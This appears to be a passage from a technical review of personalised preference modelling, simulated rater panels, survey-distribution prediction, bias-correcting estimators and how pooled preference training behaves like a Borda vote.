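The shared part of the model worked well for people who were not in its training data. Adding a personal part did not improve the predictions at any sample size. It made them 0.3 to 1.2 points worse, which is about as large as the variation between runs.

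### Could the method have found a personal signal?

Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who liked some qualities and disliked others. All of them judged the same replies, and they disagreed about which reply was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. If each user had judged replies written specially for them, a shared model could have learned to recognise those replies without learning anyone's tastes. The researchers also kept some prompts entirely out of the training data, so a model couldn't score well by memorising which reply usually won.

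In one test, a single set of preferences for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own fitted preferences predicted 91%. Over four runs, predictions from a user's own preferences were on average 40 points more accurate than predictions from another user's. The method can clearly find personal differences when they are large.

In a second test, the researchers planted a signal in the real PRISM data. They chose a direction in the embeddings, such as fluency, and removed any existing preference along it. They then altered the embeddings so that half the users preferred replies further in that direction and half preferred the opposite. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted signal to 83% with it. PRISM's short histories are therefore long enough for this method to detect a strong preference.

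But the weakest planted signal was half as large as the typical difference between two PRISM replies. A real person's interest in religious content may be far weaker, and these tests don't show how weak a preference the method can detect. Even with the artificial users, when the method had to pick out each user's preferences from everyone else's, it succeeded for only about half of them.

The researchers also tested only one base model, Skywork, and never retrained its embeddings, so the method can only use differences that Skywork already represents in a suitable form. The sample of 200 is a small part of Community Alignment and excludes comparisons in other languages. The dataset's shared prompts avoid politics and other subjects where values are most likely to matter. The result is good evidence that this method can't personalise predictions on these data, but much weaker evidence that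 people's choices contain no individual patterns to learn.

The shared part seems to capture what a particular group of annotators liked in a particular collection of replies, not what people like in general. When the researchers divided 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves, a model trained on the first half predicted the second half's choices almost as well as a model trained on the second half did (67.0% and 67.2%). But the shared part learned from PRISM scored only 59.8% on Community Alignment, below Skywork.

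It is hard to say what the shared part was. A simple preference for longer replies doesn't explain it, because word count predicted choices barely better than chance. The shared part was slightly aligned with the directions for confidence, helpfulness and fluency, but not detectably with the direction for values. However, the researchers found each direction by asking a language model for contrasting examples, and the result depended on which model wrote them. For repetition, two models' examples produced directions with a cosine similarity of −0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones.

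### A formatting error that looked like learning

Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen reply as ordinary text but each rejected reply as a list, so the rejected replies reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the rejected reply from its punctuation. Testing on held-out data didn't reveal the problem because that data had the same formatting.

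With the bug, LoRe's held-out accuracy was about 98%. After the researchers formatted both replies the same way, it fell to about 59%, roughly the same as the base reward model's. LoRe's developers privately told the researchers that the bug had affected their published accuracies, which are higher than those Eldagla and colleagues obtained. But the drop from 98% to 59% comes from the new tests, so it doesn't show how much lower each published figure should be.

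A control that swapped users' weights would have exposed the bug quickly. Brackets reveal the rejected reply equally well for every user, so the 98% would have barely changed.

### A rater's own examples against other people's

Another experiment, *PERSONAJUDGE*, did find an advantage in using a person's own history. In it, 32 professional annotators compared pairs of replies from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and chose either reply or "neutral". For each of the 21 annotators on a task, 40 judgements were available as examples and 60 were set aside for testing. A language model received between one and eight examples and predicted whether the annotator would have a preference. If it predicted that they would, it then predicted which reply they would choose.

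Three annotators had judged each conversation, so the researchers could easily run a control to test whether one annotator's examples were specific to her. They took the predictions made from the other annotators' examples for the same conversation and scored them against her answer.

| Number of examples | Harmlessness: own | Harmlessness: others' | Helpfulness: own | Helpfulness: others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
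| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

An annotator's own examples were better by an average of 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. They were better for 15 of the 21 annotators on harmlessness and 20 on helpfulness. If the model were learning about the person, one would expect the advantage to grow with more examples. It did for harmlessness, but for helpfulness it was already 4 points with one example and stayed between 4 and 5, although the paper describes the advantage as growing.

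Two helpfulness annotators almost never chose neutral, so the researchers skipped the first step for them and had the model predict only A or B. This gave the model some information about those two people before it had any examples, which may explain a little of the early gap.

Part of the gap also arises because other people's examples made the predictions worse. With no examples, the models averaged 49.6% on helpfulness. Other people's examples gave 47.1%, and the annotator's own gave 51.5% on almost the same set of judgements. The annotator's own examples therefore improved on no examples by 1.9 points, less than half of the 4.4-point gap.

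An even simpler method, always predicting each annotator's most frequent answer, did about as well. Its results were not statistically different from the model's average on either task, and it was slightly ahead on harmlessness.

The researchers also looked at judgements where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three annotators, about a fifth of the total. The model predicted 37% of these correctly for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness. Choosing among the three possible answers at random would get a third right. The paper treats the model's results as evidence of individual prediction because a model that always predicts the majority answer would get none right, but the swapped examples are stronger evidence.

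Adding annotators' explanations of their choices to the examples also raised average accuracy, from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. To give these explanations, annotators watched a replay of their work and described why they had made each choice. This took about five minutes per item, compared with less than one for the judgement itself. Records of mouse movements and clicks took no extra effort to collect but tended to make predictions worse.

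### Why the two results might differ

A lack of data can't explain why reward basis decomposition found no personal signal when *PERSONAJUDGE* did. Reward basis decomposition used Community Alignment annotators with a median of 225 pairs each, far more than the eight examples in a *PERSONAJUDGE* prompt.

The neutral option may be part of the answer. Annotators chose it for 44% of harmlessness judgements and 31% of helpfulness judgements, and some used it much more than others. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose neutral on one tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). This is a stable personal habit, but it may reflect how readily someone commits to an answer more than it reflects their values. Every pair in Eldagla and colleagues' study had a winner, so the habit could not appear there.

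The model probably did more than copy how often each person chose neutral. Prompts with two or more examples contained a balanced mix of neutral and non-neutral judgements, so they didn't reveal that rate, and the model would have had to learn when the person chose neutral.

A language model can also use examples in ways that a weighted sum can't. It may infer that the chaplain likes a religious reply only when the user has mentioned a faith. Personal weights can represent that rule only if the embeddings already contain something close to it. The explanations in *PERSONAJUDGE* state such rules directly. But even without the explanations, the swapped examples helped less than the person's own.

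Finally, *PERSONAJUDGE* did not include a shared model trained on all the annotators' judgements. Such a model might have matched the results from people's own examples, as the shared models did on PRISM and Community Alignment. Both findings could then be right, since a person's history would contain some signal but too little to improve on a well-trained shared model.

Two experiments would help show whether a model has learned the individual. Researchers could repeat the *PERSONAJUDGE* comparison without the neutral judgements, and swap annotators' examples in Community Alignment using a language model instead of fixed embeddings. If the advantage disappeared without neutral judgements, it would come mostly from how people use the answer options.

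### Preferences constructed from rubrics

Researchers can build personal signal into a benchmark instead of looking for it in real choices. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with 2,830 questions from different users, each with a rubric listing what that user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. The benchmark treats the first as the user's preferred reply, although no user chose between them.

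Among reward models given no information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash itself scored highest, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject. When it also received the user's rubric and profile, it scored 98% to 99%. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that general reward models can't recover.

The high score shows that the pairs are clear to a model given the rubric. But Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the replies from those rubrics, so it was mostly checking whether it had followed its instructions. Real users might choose the other reply because of its tone, or because they care little about an item on their rubric. The 98% is therefore not an estimate of how well any model could predict real choices.

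If the preferences were purely personal, a model that knew nothing about the user would score 50%, not 72% to 76%. Ma and colleagues explain that many rubric items overlap with ordinary good advice. For example, one user with a problem at work wanted the answer to cover communication with a supervisor, which most people would consider sensible.

Small differences in quality may also contribute. Human annotators rated the preferred replies 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. Simple classifiers given only features such as common function words or sentence length picked the preferred reply 61% to 65% of the time. The researchers present these results as evidence that style is not an adequate shortcut, but the classifiers' accuracy is well above chance.

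A personalised model on this benchmark should therefore have to beat about 75%, not 50%. General reward models usually became less accurate when they received a user's raw history. Their accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first used the history to predict the rubric. This suggests that the histories contain useful information. However, each user has only one question, so the benchmark can't show whether a model learns someone's preferences across several judgements.

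*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real conversations, with 1,000 cases in which users of a Chinese AI assistant had given negative feedback. Each case includes a profile of the user's feedback habits, age, device type, amount of AI use, stage of life, region and education. Two companion benchmarks test models with and without these profiles against real users' feedback and behaviour.

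The feedback part of the profile records whether someone tends to click "like" or "dislike", so it could easily improve predictions of satisfaction without revealing anything about what the person values. Testing models with another user's profile, and then with only the feedback habits removed, would help separate the effect of these habits from the effect of the person's values.

### The limit set by people's own consistency

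These accuracies don't show how much room is left for improvement, because people don't always repeat their own judgements. *PERSONAJUDGE* reports that it lacks a delayed retest of its annotators. Park and colleagues (2024), who simulated people's survey answers, retested participants after two weeks and divided the simulation's accuracy by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers.

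This makes results from easy and difficult questions more comparable, but a model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which people repeat their answers. Suppose a rater has a 75% chance of choosing A every time she sees a certain pair. She gives the same answer twice with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. A model that always predicts A is right more often, 75% of the time, because its answers don't vary as hers do.

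If people repeat 75% of their choices between two replies, a model's best possible accuracy is between 75% and 85%. It is 75% if they are certain about half the pairs and choose at random on the others, and 85% if they are equally unsure about every pair. These calculations assume that people don't remember their first answers. If they did, they would look more consistent than their preferences are.

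A high score relative to people's consistency also isn't evidence of personalisation, because a shared model can achieve it too. It is more useful to compare the gain from personal information with the gain that was possible:

(personalised accuracy − shared accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − shared accuracy).

The personalised model scores 60% and the shared one 58%, against a limit of 75% to 85%, so the personal information has provided only 7% to 12% of the possible improvement over the shared model.

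Consistency varies between raters as well as questions. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that removing inconsistent raters changed many of the verdicts on harm, studied PRISM and a second dataset called PluriHarms. They found that the inconsistent raters' ratings leaned in a particular direction, so the inconsistency was more than random noise. A personalised model could learn that tendency and predict the raters better without having identified any value that explains it.

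Researchers should handle inconsistent ratings differently depending on the cause. If raters have no opinion, researchers should give their ratings less weight or leave them out. Opinions formed on the spot still contain some information, but they may change with the wording, as people's choices do when they hear "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality". Researchers should interpret these opinions cautiously and try to improve the question. If a person always favours the first reply on the screen, the inconsistency is a measurement error.

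Researchers can repeat an item after a delay to identify people without a stable opinion, reword it to expose opinions formed on the spot, and reverse the order of the replies to reveal a habit of picking the first one. To find out whether raters understand "helpful" differently, researchers need to ask them how they interpreted the question or compare how different groups answer related items.

A basic retest need not take much time. If each of the 21 annotators on one *PERSONAJUDGE* task had judged ten conversations again a few weeks later, the 210 repeated judgements would have taken about three and a half hours in total. Researchers could have used them to estimate how often the group repeats its answers, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

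## Predicting how a population divides, and using simulated raters in evaluation

A model that can't tell how one person will judge a reply may still predict how a thousand people will divide over it, because some of its errors about individuals cancel out. The two main methods are to train a model directly on the shares of people who gave each answer in past surveys, and to combine predictions for many individuals or groups using the weighted sum described earlier. Both methods produce a predicted distribution, so testing them requires a measure of how far it is from the distribution of people's actual judgements.

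### Measuring the distance

Suppose 70% of people choose the first of three answers, 20% the second and 10% the third. One model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, an example that Wu and Bodhwani use. Another predicts 60%, 30% and 10%. The simplest measure is total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where P(y) is the share of people who give answer y and Q(y) is the share the model predicts. It is the amount of probability in the wrong place. Both models score ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, although the first gives no probability at all to an answer that one person in ten chose.

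Jensen-Shannon divergence penalises that omission. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / M(y)).

For the first model, M is (0.7, 0.25, 0.05). The two KL terms are 0.025 and 0.055, so the divergence is 0.040, compared with 0.007 for the second model. Many papers report the square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.20 for the first model and 0.08 for the second. Some also use a different base for the logarithm, so figures from two papers may not be comparable.

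Neither measure accounts for the order of the answers. For ordered scales, such as "very likely" to "very unlikely", researchers often use Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The earlier comparison of demographic groups' ratings used this measure.

A small distance for a whole population can hide large errors about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's earlier example, a model that reverses the 80% and 20% support in two equal groups is wrong by 0.6 for each group but exactly right overall. In a different population, where the first group made up 90%, the model would predict 26% support when the real share was 74%.

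### Training on observed shares

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained language models to predict how groups of Americans answer survey questions. The training part of their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, a regular survey by the Pew Research Center, with the answers of 22 groups, such as people who live in the South. Given a question and the name of a group, the model predicts a probability for each answer. Training minimises KL(P ‖ Q), averaged over questions and groups, where P is the group's actual distribution of answers and Q is the model's prediction. This penalises the model heavily for giving a low probability to an answer that many people chose. Training only on each group's most common answer would not teach the model what share of the group chose each of the other answers.

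The researchers tested the models on new topics from the same survey (OpinionQA) and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives average Wasserstein distances for the largest model. The last row compares the survey's respondents with random samples drawn from them, so it is roughly the best score a model could get.

| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
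|---|---|---|
| Even split between the answers | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

On OpinionQA, prompting closed 27% of the gap between an even split and the resampled respondents, while training closed 57%. More data would help only slowly, as Suh and colleagues estimate that a smaller model would need 25 times as much to bring its distance down from 0.096 to 0.07.

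Training might have taught the models what Americans think in general without teaching them how groups differ. To check, the researchers named one group in the prompt and compared the prediction with another group's real answers. A trained Llama 2 model's predictions best fitted the answers of people with similar levels of education, and the fit worsened as the gap in education grew. Real answers from these groups differ in the same way, but the untrained model's predictions showed no such pattern. Only two of the six education levels were in the training data, so some of what the model learned carried over to new groups.

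A later test was less favourable. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used SubPOP-trained models to estimate the average answer to two American Trends Panel questions. The estimates were off by 45% and 33%, compared with 48% and 31% when the researchers simply put demographics in the prompt. Two questions are less evidence than the hundreds that Suh and colleagues used, but a model that does well on average can evidently still be far off on a particular question.

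Models trained on SubPOP need no answers from a new group. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) presents a method that needs a few, but no retraining for each group. A language model turns each question and one of its answers into an embedding. A separate network takes some of these embeddings, along with the share of the group that chose each answer, and predicts the shares for other questions. During training, it repeatedly receives a random number of answers from a random group and predicts the rest. It therefore learns to adapt to a new group from the examples it is given.

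The method beat the best alternative by an average of 7.1% on 22 US groups and 8.4% on 14 countries. A "group" can also be one person, as in the earlier PRISM comparison.

### Adding up predictions without survey data

Nobody has survey shares for a question that nobody has asked yet. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to predict a country's answers without training on any. Their method predicts many small groups and combines them:

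1. **Choose characteristics.** Age and gender are always included. A language model decides whether education, religion and ethnicity matter for the question.
2. **Form groups.** The method lists every combination of these characteristics and weights each one using national statistics. A language model removes implausible combinations.
3. **Write perspectives.** A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters invents a typical member of each group and several different views that people in the group might hold.
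4. **Predict and combine.** A language model predicts a distribution of answers for each view. The method averages these within each group, then across groups.

The weights are approximate because most countries publish separate figures for each characteristic, and the method multiplies them. If 30% of adults are over 60 and 40% are religious, the method gives religious people over 60 a weight of 12%. If older people are more likely to be religious, the true figure could be 20%.

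Wu and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, using 2,088 questions and 131 countries. One baseline prompt named only the country, and another also told the model to consider several viewpoints before answering. A third baseline, Modular Pluralism, averages the predictions of models trained on texts from different communities. The table gives Jensen-Shannon distances, where lower is better.

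| Method | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Country, several viewpoints considered | 0.391 | 0.481 | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Demographic Pluralism, population weights | 0.288 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.284 |
| Demographic Pluralism, equal weights | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

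The method beat all three baselines with every model, including on a subset about health and the environment. On the full dataset, limiting the method to one view per group hurt performance more than removing the demographics or using the same characteristics for every question. Disagreement within groups therefore seems to matter at least as much as differences between groups.

Surprisingly, equal weights did slightly better than population weights. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for groups with larger weights, so population weights gave more influence to less accurate predictions. Equal weights are still a poor general rule. If a country has two groups, and an answer is chosen by 20% of the group that makes up 90% of the population and 80% of the other group, the true share is 26%, but equal weights give 50%. Wu and Bodhwani add that under equal weights, splitting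 a view in two gives it more influence.

The researchers also checked whether errors about groups were cancelling out, as in the reversed example. Using individual survey records, they calculated real distributions for 79% of the groups. Writing several views per group instead of one reduced the average distance from the real distributions by 30% for these groups and by 33% for countries, so the improvement was not just due to cancellation. However, this check did not compare a group's real answers with the predictions for a different group, as Suh and colleagues did, so the improvement could still come from predicting more disagreement in every group.

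In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues used an existing method to train the same four models on observed shares for 730 of the questions. With Mistral, this gave the best result of all, 0.217 compared with 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism on the same test questions. It did worse than Demographic Pluralism with the other three models, and with Qwen2.5 it scored 0.539, which was also worse than naming only the country. Training on observed shares can work very well, but a developer should check that it has worked for their model.

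### One model can give three different distributions

A developer could ask a chatbot which reply to the grieving user is better, A (the religious one) or B (the secular one), and read the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word. These might be one third and two thirds.

The developer could instead ask the question many times and count the answers. The counts depend on the temperature, T, because sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. About 67% of the answers would be B at a temperature of 1, 80% at 0.5, and 99.9% at 0.1. The counts may also change if the model reasons in writing before it answers.

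A third option is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each reply. The model might write "40% and 60%". This is an estimate of other people's opinions, whereas the first two methods measure which answer the model itself tends to give. A chatbot that always recommends the secular reply could still correctly predict that many people would prefer the religious one.

In *SimBench*, a benchmark described below, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that stated percentages were consistently more accurate than answer probabilities for models trained to follow instructions. This may matter for Demographic Pluralism, which reads answer probabilities from such models at a temperature of 0.1. If that setting sharpens the probabilities as it does in sampling, the model will put almost all the probability on one answer when the prompt names only the country. Averaging over many views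 would then correct a problem that asking for percentages might have avoided. However, Wu and colleagues report that their predictions stayed concentrated when more than 60% of a country agreed. Comparing the method with a baseline that uses stated percentages would show how much of the improvement remains.

### Running a simulated panel

A developer can compare two AI systems using simulated raters, which are value models that stand in for people. The developer first decides whose judgements matter and draws a panel that matches that population. For a health chatbot, the panel should resemble its users, who may be older than the general public. Combinations of characteristics should match too, since a panel can have the right numbers of women and older people but hardly any older women.

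The value model then predicts how each panel member would rate each output. Every member should rate the outputs of both systems, so that differences between raters can't explain a difference between the systems. As before, the developer should add up the predicted probabilities instead of counting each person's most likely rating.

The average rating doesn't show how much raters disagree. Suppose everyone on a panel gives one reply 3 out of 5, while half give another reply 1 and the other half give it 5. Both replies average 3, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. A developer might release the first reply and look more closely at the second, starting with which groups gave it a 1.

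Finally, the developer needs ratings from real people for a sample of the outputs. A larger simulated panel can't replace them. If a model overestimates approval by 10 points, a panel of 10,000 simulated raters will too, and the small margin of error will make the result look very reliable. The sample should include both outputs that divided the panel and outputs on which it agreed. The developer also needs enough real raters from each important group to detect errors that cancel out when the groups are combined.

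### When simulated panels match people

*SimBench* is the broadest test of how well language models predict the way groups of people answer. It combines 20 datasets, including surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and the DICES safety ratings. The score for a question is essentially

100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even split)),

so 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than dividing the probability equally between the answers. In practice, Hu and colleagues use the dataset's average in the denominator, because the formula would break down for a question on which people really were evenly divided.

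The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. If an even split is 0.30 away from people's answers, a score of 40.8 means the model's prediction is about 0.18 away. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, so 2026 models may well score higher. Giving a model more time to reason did not help.

Training models to follow instructions made their predictions more accurate when people largely agreed but less accurate when people were divided. The models were also least accurate for groups defined by religion or ideology. These are serious weaknesses for value modelling, because a developer mainly needs a simulated panel for divisive outputs and for people whose values differ.

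There is less direct evidence about AI outputs. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tested simulated users on 909 real conversations about maths tutoring or writing documents. The simulator rated the assistant's performance after each of its turns, and the researchers compared the average with the real user's rating of the conversation. Simulators trained for the task matched people's ratings better than prompted ones at every model size. But a correlation across conversations shows only that the simulator can tell better conversations from worse ones, not that a panel of simulators would disagree as much as people do, or about the same things. In the value-profile study described earlier, simulated agreement explained less than 20% of the variation in real agreement.

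Results are much stronger when language models check what a text contains or whether it breaks a stated rule. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), research assistants and a language model recorded whether a chatbot had raised particular considerations in a conversation. The model agreed with the assistants 79.0% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another (72.9%). In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a language model checked whether AI replies broke specific rules and agreed with six annotators 86.7% of the time, about as consistently as the annotators agreed with each other. One good judge may be enough for such tasks, but these results are no reason to expect a simulated panel to reproduce a difference in values.

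Simulated people can also differ from real ones in how they interact with an AI. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people of different ages, countries and English dialects as they worked on tasks with AI agents, and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable proxies. If simulated users hold the conversations in an evaluation, the panel may rate exchanges that real users would never have had.

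### Correcting the panel with a small human sample

A biased panel can still be useful if its ratings rise and fall with people's. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to estimate the bias and subtract it. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the basic formula:

estimate = (average of N simulated ratings) + (average of human rating − simulated rating for n people).

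Suppose a value model simulates 10,000 members of a population and predicts that 72% would find a reply acceptable. The developer also recruits 200 people at random from the same population. Of these, 61% find the reply acceptable, but the model, given the same information about them, predicted 70%. The prediction was 9 points too high, so the developer subtracts 9 points from 72% to get a corrected estimate of 63%.

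The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't necessarily give a more precise answer than the 200 people alone. Its variance is

Var(simulated) / N + Var(human − simulated) / n.

The first term is tiny when N is large. The second is smaller than the ordinary variance only if the differences between human and simulated ratings vary less than the human ratings do. If simulated ratings vary as much as human ones and correlate with them at 0.3, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4 times that of the human ratings, a net increase in noise.

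The remedy is to multiply every simulated rating by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the variance. Here the best value is 0.3, which reduces the variance to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 times the original. The estimate becomes 61% + 0.3 × (72% − 70%), or 61.6%.

| Method | Estimate | Typical error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people alone | 61% | 3.4 points | 200 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 63% | 4.1 points | 143 |
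| Tuned correction (λ = 0.3) | 61.6% | 3.3 points | 220 |

With well-scaled predictions, ratings from n people are equivalent to ratings from about n / (1 − R²) people, where R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the simulated ratings explain. An R² of 0.1 is equivalent to adding 11% more people, and an R² of 0.4 to adding 67% more. As earlier sections showed, information about raters usually explains little of the variation in their ratings, so 0.1 is more realistic.

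Wei and Zhu found similar results when they applied the method to 83 questions about opinions and health in two large US surveys, using census data to represent the wider population. Models trained on survey answers improved estimates of averages as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would. Prompted language models also helped, but less.

Krsteski and colleagues tried four ways of simulating answers to three survey questions, one about diet and two about opinions. Without correction, the average error was between 35% and 86%, depending on the method. A tuned correction using 100 people's answers reduced it to between 3% and 5%. Most of that reduction came from the people's answers, because adding the simulations improved precision by only 1% to 7% on average, as much as surveying one to seven more people would have. Without tuning, the corrected estimates were 32% to 43% less precise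 than estimates from the 100 people alone. The researchers also found that when human answers are limited, it is better to use most of them to correct a model than to train it.

All this assumes that the human sample represents the population. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) deals with cases where it doesn't, because online raters tend to be young and educated, or because some people skip sensitive material. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are older, but only 20 of 100 human raters are. The model predicts that 70% of each age group will find a reply safe. That is right for younger users, but the true figure for older users is 50%, so the figure for all users is 60%.

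The ordinary correction averages the errors for all 100 people, which are 0 for the 80 younger raters and −20 points for the 20 older ones. The result is −4 points, which lowers the estimate from 70% to 66%. Guerdan and colleagues instead weight each person by how common people like them are in the target population compared with the sample. Each older rater then counts 2.5 times and each younger one 0.625 times, so the correction becomes −10 points and the estimate 60%.

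Their full method also trains a model to predict human ratings from the simulated rating, the rater's characteristics and the text. It is "doubly robust" because the estimate is valid if either this model or the weights are good enough. The researchers tested it on artificial data and on versions of PRISM and DICES in which they controlled how skewed the human sample was and how good the simulated ratings were. The method's confidence intervals remained reliable at levels of skew where those of existing methods did not. Because the researchers set the quality of the simulated ratings, the tests don't show how good a language model's ratings would be.

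Weighting can't create information about people who are barely in the sample. In the example, the correction for older users depends on 20 raters, so its typical error is about 11 points. The method also assumes that raters and users with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same output alike. If older people who do paid rating tasks online are more comfortable with chatbots than other older people, and nobody recorded that, the weighted estimate will still be wrong.

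## Turning predicted judgements into a training signal

Developers can use predicted judgements to change how an AI system behaves, as well as to evaluate it. They can train one model for everyone or let answers vary by user or group. With one model, a grieving user receives a single reply, so the developer has to combine conflicting judgements about what it should be. Varying the answers avoids much of that problem, but the system then needs to know something about the user.

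In RLHF, the chatbot writes replies, a reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot to maximise

(average score) − τ · KL(new chatbot ‖ original chatbot).

The second term penalises the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(s/τ), where s is the reply's score, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, needs no separate reward model. It trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of each preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

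### Three ways to choose one reply

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users belong to one group and 40% to another. A value model predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how satisfied each group would be with each of three replies to the grieving user. Reply A is secular, B mentions faith briefly and C is a prayer.

| Reply | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | Mean | Borda count | Less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
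| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | **0.60** | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.50 | **0.4** |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | **0.52** | 0.40 | 0.2 |

Reply C has the highest mean because the second group likes it so much. The Borda count, which comes from a voting rule, is the average share of people who prefer a reply to each alternative. Reply A has the highest Borda count, since 60% of people prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group would pick B, which is neither group's favourite.

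All three rules use the same predictions, so a more accurate value model wouldn't settle which reply to give. The rules do need different information. The Borda count needs only each group's ranking of the replies. The mean also requires a common scale for how much people gain or lose, and protecting the worst-off requires knowing which group starts out worse off.

### Ordinary preference training behaves like a vote

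Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard training on everyone's pooled choices follows a particular rule for combining them, even if the developer never consciously picked one. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. If the data include every pair of replies equally often, a Bradley-Terry model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks the replies by their Borda count.

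This happens because the best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the reply that wins most often gets the highest score. In the example, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. RLHF can turn small differences like these into a strong preference for one reply. If the original chatbot gives each reply a third of the time and τ is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives A 93% of the time.

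Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, while those who needed the information may lose a lot.

The mean and the Borda count rank replies the same way if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. But in general, no method can recover the mean from pooled comparisons. Suppose the second group's score for C were 0.45 instead of 1.0. Its members would still rank C first, B second and A last, so they would make the same choices. But C's mean would fall to 0.30, and B would have the highest mean.

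Recording who made each choice helps only if the developer also keeps information about how strong each preference is. For example, the rescaled rewards in variational preference learning are average probabilities that an output beats an alternative, so averaging them over all users would produce a Borda count again.

The Borda count also depends on which replies are in the data. If we add a clumsier version of B that every rater ranks just below B, nobody's favourite changes, but B wins one more comparison per rater. Its Borda count rises to 0.67 while A's stays at 0.60, so B becomes the winner.

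Raters can exploit this. If the second group in the original example pretends to prefer B to C, B's count rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and B beats A. The group gives up on its favourite but avoids the reply it likes least. To do this well, raters need some idea of how others will vote, which is hard to get in an anonymous labelling task but easier for an organised campaign.

### Learning a range of scores

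Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for each reply and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters for that reply, and it should stay wide however much data the developer collects.

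The researchers tested this on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, where raters judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They removed the labels showing which criterion applied. The text of the replies explained 77% to 89% of the variation in scores when they trained the first version on either type of judgement alone, but only 53% when they combined them. This drop showed that the method could detect missing information.

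The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. The second distributional version did so 32% of the time when they ranked answers by average score, but only 13% of the time when they used the bottom 1% of each answer's range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% either way, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

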